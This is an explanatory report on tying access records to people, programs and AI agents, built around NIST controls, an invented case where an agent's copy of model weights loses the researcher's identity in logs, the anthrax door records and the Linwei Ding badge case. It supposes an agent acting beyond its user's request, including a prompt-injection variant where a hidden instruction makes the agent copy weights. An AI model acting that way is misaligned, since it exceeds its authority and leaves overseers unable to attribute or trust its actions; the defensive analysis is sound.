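# Attributing access to people, programs and AI agents in secure AI facilities

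## How an access record is tied to a person or a program

In a secure research facility, a door controller writes an access record when someone presents a badge, a workstation writes one when someone logs on, and a storage system can write one whenever a user or program reads a file. Each record contains the identity used, the action and the time. Attribution means establishing which person, program or agent performed the action, and on whose authority. Security staff rely on attribution to tell permitted work from misuse, as do investigators after a leak or theft.

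Engineers designed most access records to identify a person, but much of the activity in a modern computing centre happens with nobody at the keyboard. Scheduled jobs start at night, and service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, move files between machines. AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools and credentials, now do some of the work that researchers once did by hand. In a laboratory that develops AI, the files these agents can access can include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the laboratory has good reason to identify the person responsible for each copy.

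*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) states precisely what a conventional access record should contain. It is a catalogue of safeguards, or controls, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, though private companies may also adopt it. Specialists call it SP 800-53, here in its fifth revision, and refer to each control by a short code such as IA-2.

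### Four steps behind a log entry

Everyday speech folds four operations into the phrase "logging in". They supply different evidence, and attribution depends on keeping them apart.

Identification is the claim to be someone or something, made with a label such as a user name, badge number or account name that can be recorded in the log. Under control IA-4, organisations assign these labels to individuals, groups, roles, services and devices, and block the reuse of a label for a period they choose. Without this waiting period, a departed employee's user name could pass straight to a new employee, and earlier log entries would then point to the wrong person.

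Authentication tests the claim by checking a credential that the claimant presents, such as a password, badge, cryptographic key, certificate or fingerprint. A successful check shows only that somebody or something presented a valid credential. Concluding that the presenter was the rightful holder is an inference, and its reliability depends on how carefully the organisation issued and guarded the credential. Control IA-5 therefore begins with verifying the identity of whoever receives the credential.

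Authorisation determines whether the authenticated identity may do what it has requested. The decision depends on a right that somebody granted, so a record of the decision could be used to identify that person. NIST mentions the access rule behind a decision only as optional content for a log entry.

Logging records the result, but only for selected events. Under control AU-2, the organisation chooses which events to log. NIST gives the example of a system that can log every file access but does so only in specific circumstances because of the burden on performance. The absence of an entry is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

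The same division applies to AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry separate questions about identifying, authenticating and authorising agents, and about auditing what they did.

### The attribution chain

An investigator attributes an action by working backwards from the log entry to a process, which is a running program, and then to the session, the stretch of activity that began with a log-on. The session leads to the credential that opened it, and the credential leads to the person who authorised the action. These links make up the attribution chain, and each rests on an assumption that the investigator cannot confirm from the log entry alone.

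Linking an action to a process assumes that the logging software recorded the event and that nobody altered the entry afterwards. NIST warns that privileged users whose own activity is being audited, such as administrators, may inhibit the logging or modify the records. It suggests keeping the records on a physically separate system or on write-once media.

An investigator who traces a process back to a session assumes that the program kept the identity with which the session began. This assumption fails whenever one program passes a request to another that runs under a service account. The new entry then shows only the service account, unless someone has set up the programs to pass the original identity along with the request.

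Attributing a session's activity to the credential that opened it assumes that whoever opened the session stayed in control of it. That assumption fails when someone else uses an unlocked workstation or a stolen session token, the string that a system accepts in place of a new log-on.

A credential identifies a person only if one person holds it, because the access record cannot tell apart people who share it. NIST's remedies are to authenticate people individually before they reach a shared account and to change a group's password when its membership changes. The problem is worse for keys that programs use. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about identity for AI agents, notes that a static API key, the string one program uses to call another's service, does not prove identity, because any person or service with the key can make the call. Tying a record to a person also assumes that the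 credential's holder authorised the action, which is easy to overlook because it is nearly always true of a person at a keyboard. When the holder is a program, the authoriser's name has to come from another record.

### What the NIST controls require

Control IA-2 requires organisations to identify and authenticate each user uniquely and to "associate that unique identification with processes acting on behalf of those users". This wording dates from 2020 and has not changed since. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication*, a page of the US government's programme for approving cloud services, gives the identical sentence in a catalogue last modified in May 2026. The previous revision, reproduced online in CSF Tools' *IA-2*, was looser. It called for identifying and authenticating users "(or processes acting on behalf of organizational users)", so an organisation could comply by authenticating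 the process alone.

IA-2 leaves a gap in attribution because its guidance exempts access through group credentials where the organisation has authorised their use without individual authentication. Organisations "may require" unique identification of the people who use a group account, but the control does not oblige them to.

Under control AU-3, each audit record should establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any "individuals, subjects, or objects/entities" associated with it. The last item is deliberately broad, and the guidance accepts "user or process identifiers", so an entry that names only a service account is complete. Only an enhancement, AU-3(1), mentions the individual identities of people who use a group account, as information that organisations may consider adding.

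Control AU-10 concerns non-repudiation, which NIST's glossary defines as protection against an individual's false denial of having performed an action. The control calls for irrefutable evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" has performed actions the organisation specifies. A laboratory that wanted this protection for copies of its weights would have to specify copying them as one of those actions. Digital signatures are the usual means, and the examples in the guidance include sending an email, signing a contract and approving a purchase.

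Across these controls, NIST treats a process as an extension of a person. That was a fair approximation for most of the history of computing. Someone writes a backup script, someone schedules it, and the script performs the steps in the file. If it copies the wrong directory, the error can be traced to a line of code and the person who wrote it. The phrase "on behalf of" is adequate here because a person decided beforehand what the script would do.

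An AI agent decides part of that content itself. NIST describes agents that work from broad instructions and try several paths to a goal, sometimes with tools or data that nobody expected them to use. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can limit an agent to the rights it needs when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how to tie its actions to a human authorisation. Their paper offers no answers because it is a request for comment. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, was still inviting feedback after the comment period closed, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

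AU-10 protects against false denials, and its drafters had little reason to foresee agents that take steps their users never asked for. A researcher whose agent took such a step can truthfully deny it, yet a signature made with her key would still count as irrefutable evidence against her. NIST says that agents running under a user's own account undermine non-repudiation because they may act without the user's full understanding or consent. A human assistant, who also chooses his own steps, usually carries his own badge. NIST similarly recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials and binding these to the user or system that operates it.

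### An example: one terabyte of weights

The following case is invented but ordinary. A researcher, Mara Lind, asks an AI agent to prepare a test of a new model on computing cluster B. The test needs the model's weights, which are on cluster A. The agent submits a job to the scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines. The job runs under a storage service account, svc-storage, and copies one terabyte. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

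| Time | Log | Identity in the entry | Content of the entry | Does it lead to Lind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Door | Badge 4417, Mara Lind | Laboratory door opened | Yes |
| 09:06:40 | Workstation | mlind | Log-on with smart card and PIN | Yes |
| 09:14:03 | Agent | mlind, agent session 5531 | Instruction to get the test ready on cluster B | Yes |
| 09:15:27 | Agent | Agent session 5531 | Call to the job-submission tool | Yes, through the session number |
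| 09:15:28 | Job scheduler | agent-runner | Job 88213 accepted, to run as svc-storage | **No: her name disappears here** |
| 09:16:02 | Storage | svc-storage | Copy of weights from cluster A begins | No |
| 09:29:22 | Storage | svc-storage | Copy to cluster B complete, 1 terabyte | No |

The records lose the link to Lind between two entries one second apart. The agent platform authenticated Lind and associated the session with her. It then presented the scheduler with its own account, agent-runner, which every agent in the laboratory uses. The scheduler confirmed that agent-runner may submit jobs and recorded that account. Nothing malfunctioned. Assuming the final storage entry also holds the network address of the machine that ran the job, it contains all six items that AU-3 lists: a copy, at 09:29:22, on cluster B, from that address, successful, by svc-storage. On a strict reading of IA-2,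 however, the laboratory has failed to associate Lind's identification with a process acting for her. One could argue that the job acts for the storage service instead, and the text of the control does not settle the question.

NIST describes the same loss of identity between organisations, though here it happens inside one building. Tracking a requester's identity across organisations can be difficult and can reduce performance and privacy, so the initial system often records who made the request and later systems record only that it came from an authorised individual.

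An investigator could still try to match the records by time. NIST provides for this with control AU-12(1), a system-wide trail in which time stamps from different machines agree to within a set tolerance. If little else is running, a tool call at 09:15:27 and a job at 09:15:28 are a convincing match. If thirty agents submitted jobs in that second, there are thirty candidates, and clocks that agree only to within hundreds of milliseconds make the order of events unreliable too. The door log helps less than it would with a human suspect. NIST suggests comparing door records with system logs because knowing whether a person was in the facility at the moment of access may help an investigation. But the agent would have kept working if Lind had left at 09:15, so her absence would prove nothing.

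Two extra fields would repair the record. If the scheduler's entry held agent session 5531 and the storage entries held job 88213, anyone could trace the copied file to Lind in a minute. Tokens that name both the person and the agent do this more robustly. More entries of the existing kind would not help. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that when a rule depends on a field that all the relevant entries lack, nobody can decide from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. Suppose the laboratory's rule is that only members of the model team may start a copy of the weights. The storage log has no field for a person, so compliance with the rule is undecidable from that log.

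### Executing, authorising and intending

Even a repaired record leaves room for confusion, because "who did it?" can mean what executed the action, who authorised it, or who intended it. When a person copies a file by hand, the answers are usually the same and a single name in a log can stand for all three, but in Lind's case they differ.

Execution is the easiest to establish. The storage log shows that a process belonging to job 88213 copied the weights under svc-storage. Nian and colleagues find that, with agents, systems that log at the moment of action generally capture the immediate executor more reliably than the chain of delegation above it, which may run from user to agent to skill to tool to service.

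The example involves three authorisations. An administrator once gave svc-storage the right to read the weights, someone else allowed agents to submit jobs under that account, and Lind authorised the agent to prepare a test. The storage system checked only the first, so in the narrow sense the copy was authorised, by a person who had never heard of the test. Whether Lind could have authorised it depends on whether she had any right to the weights herself, which no system checked. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, separates the two checks needed here: authenticating the agent as the software it claims to be, and authenticating the user while capturing her intent to delegate specific permissions. The laboratory authenticated the agent at the scheduler and Lind at the workstation, but it did not capture what she meant to delegate, and it never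 linked the two checks. Requiring human approval would add a name to the record, but the approval may not be a considered decision. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests from agents learn to click "allow" by reflex. Dual authorization, under which a command runs only after two authorised people approve it, would record two names but carries the same risk.

Intention is the hardest to establish. South contrasts the agent with ordinary software, where a button click is a "clear, auditable grant of intent". An agent has to interpret an instruction given in plain language. When Lind asked for a test to be ready on cluster B, she may have known that this meant moving the weights, or she may have assumed that a copy was already there. In one variation of the case, Lind wants to steal the model and words her request as a test to avoid attention. In another, she is innocent, but a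 document that the agent read while preparing the test contained a hidden instruction to copy the weights, an attack known as prompt injection. The scheduler and storage entries are identical in all these versions.

Telling them apart takes a different kind of evidence. For a human suspect, NIST provides for session auditing, which can record keystrokes, websites visited and file transfers. Organisations switch it on in defined circumstances, such as when they suspect a particular person. The equivalent record for an agent would contain the full text of the instruction, everything the agent read, and each step it took, in order. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the origin of prompts and input data, which would expose the hidden instruction. They also ask how agents might log their "actions and intent" in a form that nobody can tamper with. Logging intent is the more doubtful part. A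 tamper-proof log can guarantee that the agent produced a given statement of its purpose at 09:15, but not that the statement explains the copy. If an injected document was steering the agent, the stated purpose may just repeat what the attacker wrote.

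## Door records in the 2001 anthrax investigation

The door log was of little use in Mara Lind's case because her agent would have kept working whether or not she was in the building. Door records mattered far more in the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters because the alleged crime required someone to work at a laboratory bench.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and to two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Genetic tests led investigators to a single batch of spores, RMR-1029, at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist there, had created the batch and was its custodian. He kept it in suite B3 of Building 1425, one of the high-containment areas known as hot suites, where staff change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out.

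The Department of Justice concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that Ivins alone mailed the letters. No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins died of an overdose on 29 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment.

### The hours in suite B3

Ivins swiped a security card when he entered the suite and again when he left, according to ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*, part of a joint investigation with Frontline and McClatchy. The records therefore show when each visit began and how long it lasted. Investigators found that he spent 8 hours 48 minutes in the suite on evenings and weekends from January to July 2001, or about 75 minutes a month. The total was 11 hours 15 minutes in August, 31 hours 28 minutes in September, 16 hours 13 minutes in October, 6 hours 20 minutes in November and 3 hours 4 minutes in December.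 The Justice Department also looked at the two years before and the year after, and found no similar period.

Someone posted the first letters between 5 p.m. on Monday 17 September and noon the next day, and the letters to the senators between 3 p.m. on Saturday 6 October and noon on Tuesday 9 October. The department lists these nights before the two mailings:

| Night | In Building 1425 | Time in suite B3 | Reason in the notebooks |
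|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 14 Sept | 8:54 p.m. – 12:22 a.m. | 2 h 15 min | None |
| Sat 15 Sept | 8:05 – 11:59 p.m. | 2 h 15 min | None |
| Sun 16 Sept | 6:38 – 9:52 p.m. | 2 h 37 min | None |
| Fri 28 Sept | 7:16 – 10:59 p.m. | 1 h 42 min | Check on a colleague's mice |
| Sat 29 Sept | 8:02 – 11:18 p.m. | 1 h 20 min | Check on mice |
| Sun 30 Sept | 9:53 p.m. – 12:04 a.m. | 1 h 18 min | Check on mice |
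| Mon 1 Oct | 9:14 – 10:43 p.m. | 20 min | Check on mice |
| Tue 2 Oct | 7:24 – 9:39 p.m. | 23 min | Check on mice |
| Wed 3 Oct | 7:25 – 10:55 p.m. | 2 h 59 min | None |
| Thu 4 Oct | 6:10 – 10:12 p.m. | 3 h 33 min | None |
| Fri 5 Oct | 7:40 p.m. – 12:43 a.m. | 3 h 42 min | None |

Fourteen people, including Ivins, had access to the suite in September and October. The other 13 came during standard working hours, with a few exceptions, and the department found a legitimate reason for each of their off-hours visits. It also found that none of them had been alone there long enough to do the alleged work.

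*Rachel Lieber* (Moughty, 2011) is an interview with the lead prosecutor, who would have shown a jury this comparison early in the trial. On one of Lieber's first days on the case, an agent showed her a chart of everyone's hours, and Ivins's nights stood out at once. Her spoken figures are less precise than the written ones. She mentions 20 or 30 hours of overtime in a week, which is hard to reconcile with the department's monthly totals.

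### From a card to an act

The keycard system recorded that a card issued to Ivins opened the suite at certain times. It did not record who was holding the card. A biometric reader at the door would have strengthened the inference that it was Ivins, but this was hardly in doubt because he accepted that he had been there and offered reasons for it. His notebook entries also place him in the suite on five of the nights.

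Investigators inferred that Ivins was alone from the absence of other people's card records. This inference holds only if everyone who went in used a card, and a colleague who followed him through an open door would have left no record. An FBI file from 2006 describes a plan to compare the keycard records with attendance schedules, notebooks and interview statements, which could catch some errors of this kind. The keycard records began in August 1998, ten months after Ivins created RMR-1029, so for the earlier months investigators had to rely on notebooks, publications, interviews and vaccination lists. In February 2005 an FBI agent searched the keycard records for scientists who had reportedly visited the institute around May 1998, and found none of their names. Visits at that time would have predated the records, so the missing names do not show that the scientists never came.

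The door records do not show what Ivins did inside. To connect his presence to the alleged work, the Justice Department relied on the genetic match, his skill with anthrax, the equipment available to him and the lack of any notebook entry explaining the longest visits. It also consulted a microbiologist from another Army laboratory, who judged the hours consistent with preparing the letters. That opinion is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same hours would be consistent with any unrecorded task that took as long.

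Access records place Ivins in the library at Fort Detrick for 14 minutes on the evening of 22 September and 13 minutes on the evening of 28 September, with no other researcher present. The library had a photocopier, and the anthrax letters were photocopies, so the Justice Department cites the visits as unusual. But investigators had compared marks on the senators' letters with sample copies from machines in or near every known laboratory that held virulent anthrax of the same strain, and found no match. The door records are accurate as far as anyone knows, but they don't show whether Ivins used the photocopier or what he copied if he did.

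The family of Robert Stevens, the first victim, sued the government, whose lawyers initially told the court that Ivins's containment laboratory in suite B3 lacked the specialised equipment needed to make the powder. In July 2011 they withdrew statements that had cast doubt on the FBI's finding, according to *Justice Department Retracts Statements on Anthrax Lab* (Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg, 2011). PBS's *Judge Allows Feds to Revise Filing in Anthrax Case* reports that the revised filing placed a small drying device in the containment laboratory and a larger machine in a less secure laboratory elsewhere in the facility. If Ivins used the larger machine, the B3 door records would not show when he did so. Frontline's interviewer asked Lieber whether anything proved that Ivins had been "in those rooms" at the time. She replied that investigators had looked for keycard records and found none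 for the period. She was presumably speaking of other rooms, since records for B3 do exist.

The same difficulty arises with the mailing. On 17 September Ivins took four hours' leave, returned to his office at 7 p.m. for 13 minutes, and was back at work by 7:02 the next morning. He therefore had almost 12 hours to drive to the mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, and back, a trip ProPublica puts at seven hours, but no record places him in Princeton. Door records are more useful for ruling people out. RMR-1029 had also gone to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest, a 16-hour round trip from Princeton. Of the 42 people who had entered the room where the laboratory stored it, 37 worked full shifts on both 17 and 18 September and so could not have driven to Princeton and back.

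The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the laboratory science that linked the letters to RMR-1029. According to Lieber, its panel found the evidence for that link suggestive, had no access to the investigative files and gave no opinion on guilt. The review doesn't change the hours recorded in B3, but those hours would lose most of their significance if the spores had come from somewhere else.

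### The dispute over the late nights

An FBI agent's search-warrant affidavit lists Ivins's failure to explain his late hours among the reasons for investigating him. He did tell investigators that he went to the laboratory to escape a difficult home life, and that he went into the suite, rather than just his office, to avoid a security guard who harassed him. The Justice Department replied that he had been through other difficult periods without spending such hours in the suite, and that his emails from the days around the first mailing describe an improving home life. It also checked his account of the guard against the guard's access records, which rarely placed the two men on the same side of the building. According to Lieber, Ivins eventually conceded that he had no good reason.

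Ivins's former boss gives a more sympathetic version in Frontline's *The Anthrax Files* (2011). When he asked Ivins what he had been doing on those nights, Ivins asked whether his boss could remember what he had done in the suite ten years earlier. At most seven years had passed, but the point is fair. An innocent man might well have forgotten, so Ivins's failure to explain the hours is weaker evidence because it came so long afterward.

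Reporters also questioned why the FBI's chart covered night hours in only one laboratory. Frontline found that Ivins often worked late in other laboratories and offices at the institute. In ProPublica's *The FBI Responds to Our Anthrax Stories*, Michael Kortan, the bureau's assistant director for public affairs, answers that what mattered was Ivins's long hours alone in the hot suites, where staff handled the anthrax linked to the letters. Lieber accepts that Ivins may sometimes have been in his office late. These positions are compatible, because Ivins's night hours in B3 were unusual even though he was often in the building late.

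Colleagues also explained those hours by saying that Ivins was checking on vaccinated animals and that some of the experiments were time-sensitive. Lieber replies that the experiments belonged to other people and that a check would justify 20 or 30 minutes, an hour at most. By her estimate, a check would explain two of the eight consecutive nights before the second mailing, 1 and 2 October, when Ivins stayed for 20 and 23 minutes. The three nights before those ran longer than a check required. Checking on the animals does not explain the three nights before each mailing, and those six nights are the core of the case from the door records.

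The timing of the hours is a further problem for the prosecution. The letters were dated 11 September, as if in response to that day's attacks. But the September nights in the table total under 11 and a half hours, so about 20 of the month's 31 hours fell on other dates. Frontline's interviewer told Lieber that Ivins had spent 33 hours in the suite before 11 September, a count that must include hours from August, and only eight between the attacks and the first mailing. Lieber suggested that Ivins might already have had spores ready and taken the attacks as his cue, or might have grown them afterwards. "We just don't know," she said. Most of the rise in hours before the first mailing therefore has no agreed explanation in the account of the crime.

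### What entry records must now contain

US rules now require laboratories to keep entry records if they hold select agents and toxins, the pathogens and poisons that the government regulates as severe threats. Section 73.17 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) requires a record of every entry into an area that contains them, including the person's name, the name of any escort, and the date and time. The Department of Agriculture's parallel rule, 9 CFR Part 121, has the same requirement, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* also describes.

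The item does not mention exit times. A log with only the listed details would have recorded when Ivins entered B3, but not that he stayed for over two hours or that an earlier visitor had already left. Fort Detrick's 2001 system recorded more than this minimum, and the case against Ivins depended on the extra entries. The item also does not require a record of what anyone did inside.

Inventory records are closer evidence of the act than door records because they connect a person with the material. For toxins, section 17 requires a record of who removed them from storage, who returned them, when, and how much. Ivins kept a similar log for RMR-1029, but a log is a poor check on the custodian who fills it in. Investigators found that his omitted 14 withdrawals, some his own and some transfers to other researchers, and that about 220 millilitres were unaccounted for.

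### Two people in the room

Fort Detrick's rules in 2001 allowed Ivins to work alone. Two-person integrity, a rule that proposals for guarding model weights also include, would have forbidden it. The argument for such a rule is that a second person may notice things a door reader cannot record. The Justice Department relied on the same assumption when it argued that openly drying anthrax would have alarmed colleagues, so the culprit must have worked when nobody was there.

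Researchers at the Midwestern laboratory were never alone in the room during working hours. On the only four nights when anyone worked late, two employees were always present, and the pair changed each night. The department cites this in clearing the staff, but it also cites other facts, such as their shifts, the distance to Princeton and the origin of the envelopes, so it is hard to tell how much the presence of a second person helped to clear them.

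A two-person rule also takes more staff time. A 20-minute check on mice at nine in the evening would require two trained and vaccinated people, who would both have to change and shower. Each companion also needs access to the pathogen, which gives investigators more people to rule out later. In this case they ruled out as many as 419 people, according to PBS's *Secret Reports*.

A companion may also fail to understand the work. Ivins's technicians grew spores for him for years. The senior technician believed she was adding to the existing stock, RMR-1029, while the junior one thought it had run out and she was replacing it. Nobody added anything to RMR-1029 after 1997, and investigators never found out what happened to the technicians' spores. Both women could have testified that the work took place, but neither knew what it was for. The Midwestern laboratory's billing records partly solved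 this problem, because staff had to bill every minute in the room to a contract. An investigator there could compare the time on the door record with a stated purpose, and ask a second person whether the two agreed.

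## A borrowed badge at Google, and what biometrics add

Investigators in the anthrax case could assume that the man using Ivins's card was Ivins. The same assumption would have misled Google's investigators about Linwei Ding, a software engineer. On three days in December 2023, someone scanned Ding's badge at his California office while he was in China.

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. From May 2022 he copied confidential documents about those data centres to a private account, and by May 2023 he had founded a start-up in China to build a similar system. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. The judge has since overturned half the convictions, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

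### What Ding copied

The documents described Google's AI chips, the machines that house them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They were designs rather than model weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) says that Ding's job entitled him to read confidential material of this kind, so a log of him opening the files would have looked like normal work.

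Ding's offence was to copy the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turn the notes into PDF files and upload them to a personal Google Cloud account, which he did periodically from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Google had a data loss prevention system, software that watches for sensitive files leaving the network, but a Google security manager testified that the copying had removed the information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The Wire China's account of the trial adds that the software relied on details such as the author's identifier and the folder a document came from. Google's logs still tied each upload to Ding's account, but they no longer linked the uploaded file to the document it was copied from.

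The prosecutors' count of the files rose as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number at more than 500, and the February 2025 version put it at more than 1,000. By the trial, prosecutors were alleging over 1,200 documents with more than 14,000 pages, 105 of which they called trade secrets. The dates of the main uploads stayed the same, so the increase reflects a fuller count and not later copying.

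### How Google found out

Google first noticed Ding on 2 December 2023, after he sent 66 files from China to a second personal account. His main uploads had ended seven months earlier. According to The Wire China, some of the 66 files contained information about Google employees, and the security team wondered whether he was planning to take colleagues with him to a new job.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video call on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all copies, and Fuller closed the case. The logs of the earlier uploads already existed, but Google did not search Ding's full history until the end of the month.

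Someone outside the company, still unidentified, prompted that search by telling Google that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing on 24 November. Google suspended his network access within about an hour, reviewed his past activity and found the uploads. The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. The laptop's logs recorded the deletions, and the FBI later found more than 1,000 of the files in his personal account.

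Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows such cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". Google's witnesses pointed to the volume of data. One system recorded about 3 trillion data points of employee activity a day, and another logged six million uploads and downloads. A rule that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those transfers would give analysts 600 false alarms a day. That explains how Google could have missed the first uploads, but it is a weaker excuse for closing the case on 8 December, when the company had one named employee to look at.

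### The badge scans

On or about 29 December, investigators watched camera footage from the entrance to Ding's building. They saw another employee scan his badge on Monday 4, Wednesday 6 and Friday 8 December. The employee, an intern, told Google that Ding had asked her to scan it from time to time so that he would seem to be at the office. She testified that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a company.

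The badge system worked correctly. It recorded that Ding's badge was at the reader, and it was. The false part was the inference from credential to person, and several other records contradicted it:

| Record | What it showed | What Google did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Badge log | Ding's badge at his office on 4, 6 and 8 December | Took it at face value until late December |
| Upload log | Files sent to a personal account on 2 December, while Ding was in China | Detected the upload and arranged the call |
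| Laptop's network address | A location in China | Raised no alert about the mismatch |
| Video call, 8 December | Ding in a very dark room at 9 a.m. Pacific time | Closed the case |
| Entrance camera | Another employee holding Ding's badge | Watched the footage about three weeks later |

Fuller testified that Ding did not seem to be in the office during the call, which took place at 1 a.m. China time. Somebody scanned Ding's badge in California on the same date. An employee may take a morning call at home and come in afterwards, so neither his apparent absence nor the scan was suspicious alone, but together they were at least a reason to check the network address of his laptop.

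Google had a system meant to do that checking. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a database that combined badge times, network addresses and login records. If an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the system was supposed to raise an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Prosecutors cited it as one of the reasonable measures Google took to protect its secrets. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy in Ding's case. It is unclear why. The software may have compared only events close together in time, or someone may have dismissed an alert.

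The borrowed badge should have made Ding easier to catch, because one person cannot connect from China and scan a badge in California at the same time. Without the scans, a connection from China might have been explained by a business trip. The false scans protected Ding only because nobody compared the badge records with the connection records.

The intern also testified that swiping for colleagues was not uncommon after Google introduced a return-to-office policy in 2023. She had an obvious interest in making it sound normal, but the explanation is plausible. Once a company uses door records to judge attendance, employees who want to be elsewhere have a reason to lend their badges. Most of them will not be concealing anything like a start-up, but their false entries make it harder for the security team to spot someone who is.

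### The verdict and the sentence

Ding's lawyers did not deny the copying. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Lora Krsulich told the jury the documents were not trade secrets because much of the technology already appeared in Google's published patents. She said some pages, including a picture of a cartoon, were wrongly labelled "Confidential". An expert for the defence doubted that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed them to anyone.

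After an 11-day trial and less than three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts on 20 August 2026 but left the theft counts standing, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) and other outlets reported.

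His reason, according to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, was that there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Google could date the uploads to the day from its logs. But the presentations and memos that the indictment cites as evidence of this intent come from November and December 2023, more than six months after the main uploads ended.

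Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while Ding asked for home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. The fine was $25,000 according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

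### How a biometric reader decides

A biometric reader at the entrance would have made the intern's errand much harder. It measures a physical feature, usually a fingerprint, face or iris pattern, and compares it with a measurement on file.

The process begins with enrolment, when a member of staff checks the new employee's identity and a sensor takes one or more samples of, say, her right index finger. Software reduces these to a template, a compact description of the features that distinguish one finger from another, such as the points where ridges end or fork. The system stores the template under her name. Every later check depends on this step, so if someone else's finger is enrolled under her name, the reader will admit that person as her for years.

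At the door, the sensor takes a new sample, and the software extracts its features and scores their similarity to the template. Two samples from one finger never match exactly, because the finger may be dry, cold or at a different angle, so the door opens if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator.

Any threshold allows two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. An operator can lower both only with a better sensor, better software or more samples.

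US rules for classified facilities limit both kinds of error. Intelligence Community Directive 705 covers the rooms where US intelligence agencies keep their most closely guarded material. The accompanying *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* allow an automated entry system at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of admitting an unauthorised person and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of rejecting an authorised one. These limits apply to the decision at the door, so they are close to the two comparison rates but not quite the same.

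NIST's guideline on digital logins, SP 800-63B-4 (2025), also sets a maximum false match rate of 1 in 10,000. It is far more tolerant of wrongful rejections, calling for a false non-match rate below 5%. The difference is reasonable because someone whose phone rejects her thumb can try again or type a PIN, while someone stuck outside a secure room needs a guard.

### What the error rates mean in practice

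The protection from a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 depends on how many comparisons the system makes. If an employee presents a badge and then a finger, the system uses the badge to look up one fingerprint template and makes one comparison. An impostor with a borrowed badge succeeds 0.01% of the time. The intern's three scans would have had about a 0.03% chance of producing even one entry in Ding's name.

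Suppose instead that the door has no badge reader and identifies people by finger alone. The system must now search every template on file. With 500 people enrolled, an outsider gets 500 chances to resemble somebody. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9%. The same calculation applies to employees. On a day with 2,000 entries, nearly 100 searches would turn up a colleague's template above the threshold as well as the right one. Good software picks the higher score, which is usually the right person's. A system that stopped at the first match would open the door correctly and sometimes log the wrong name, which does little harm to security at the entrance and a good deal to any later investigation.

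The false rejection rate is how often the system refuses people it should admit. A facility with 2,000 entries a day should expect about two wrongful refusals daily at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 100 at 5%. A second attempt helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because a finger that was too dry to read the first time will probably still be too dry.

Even two refusals a day require a fallback procedure, which an impostor can also use. If a guard admits people on their badge alone whenever the reader rejects them, an impostor with someone else's badge can still get in. Visitors have no template, so they also need a separate procedure that an impostor can use. Ding came in on a guest badge the morning after Google suspended his network access.

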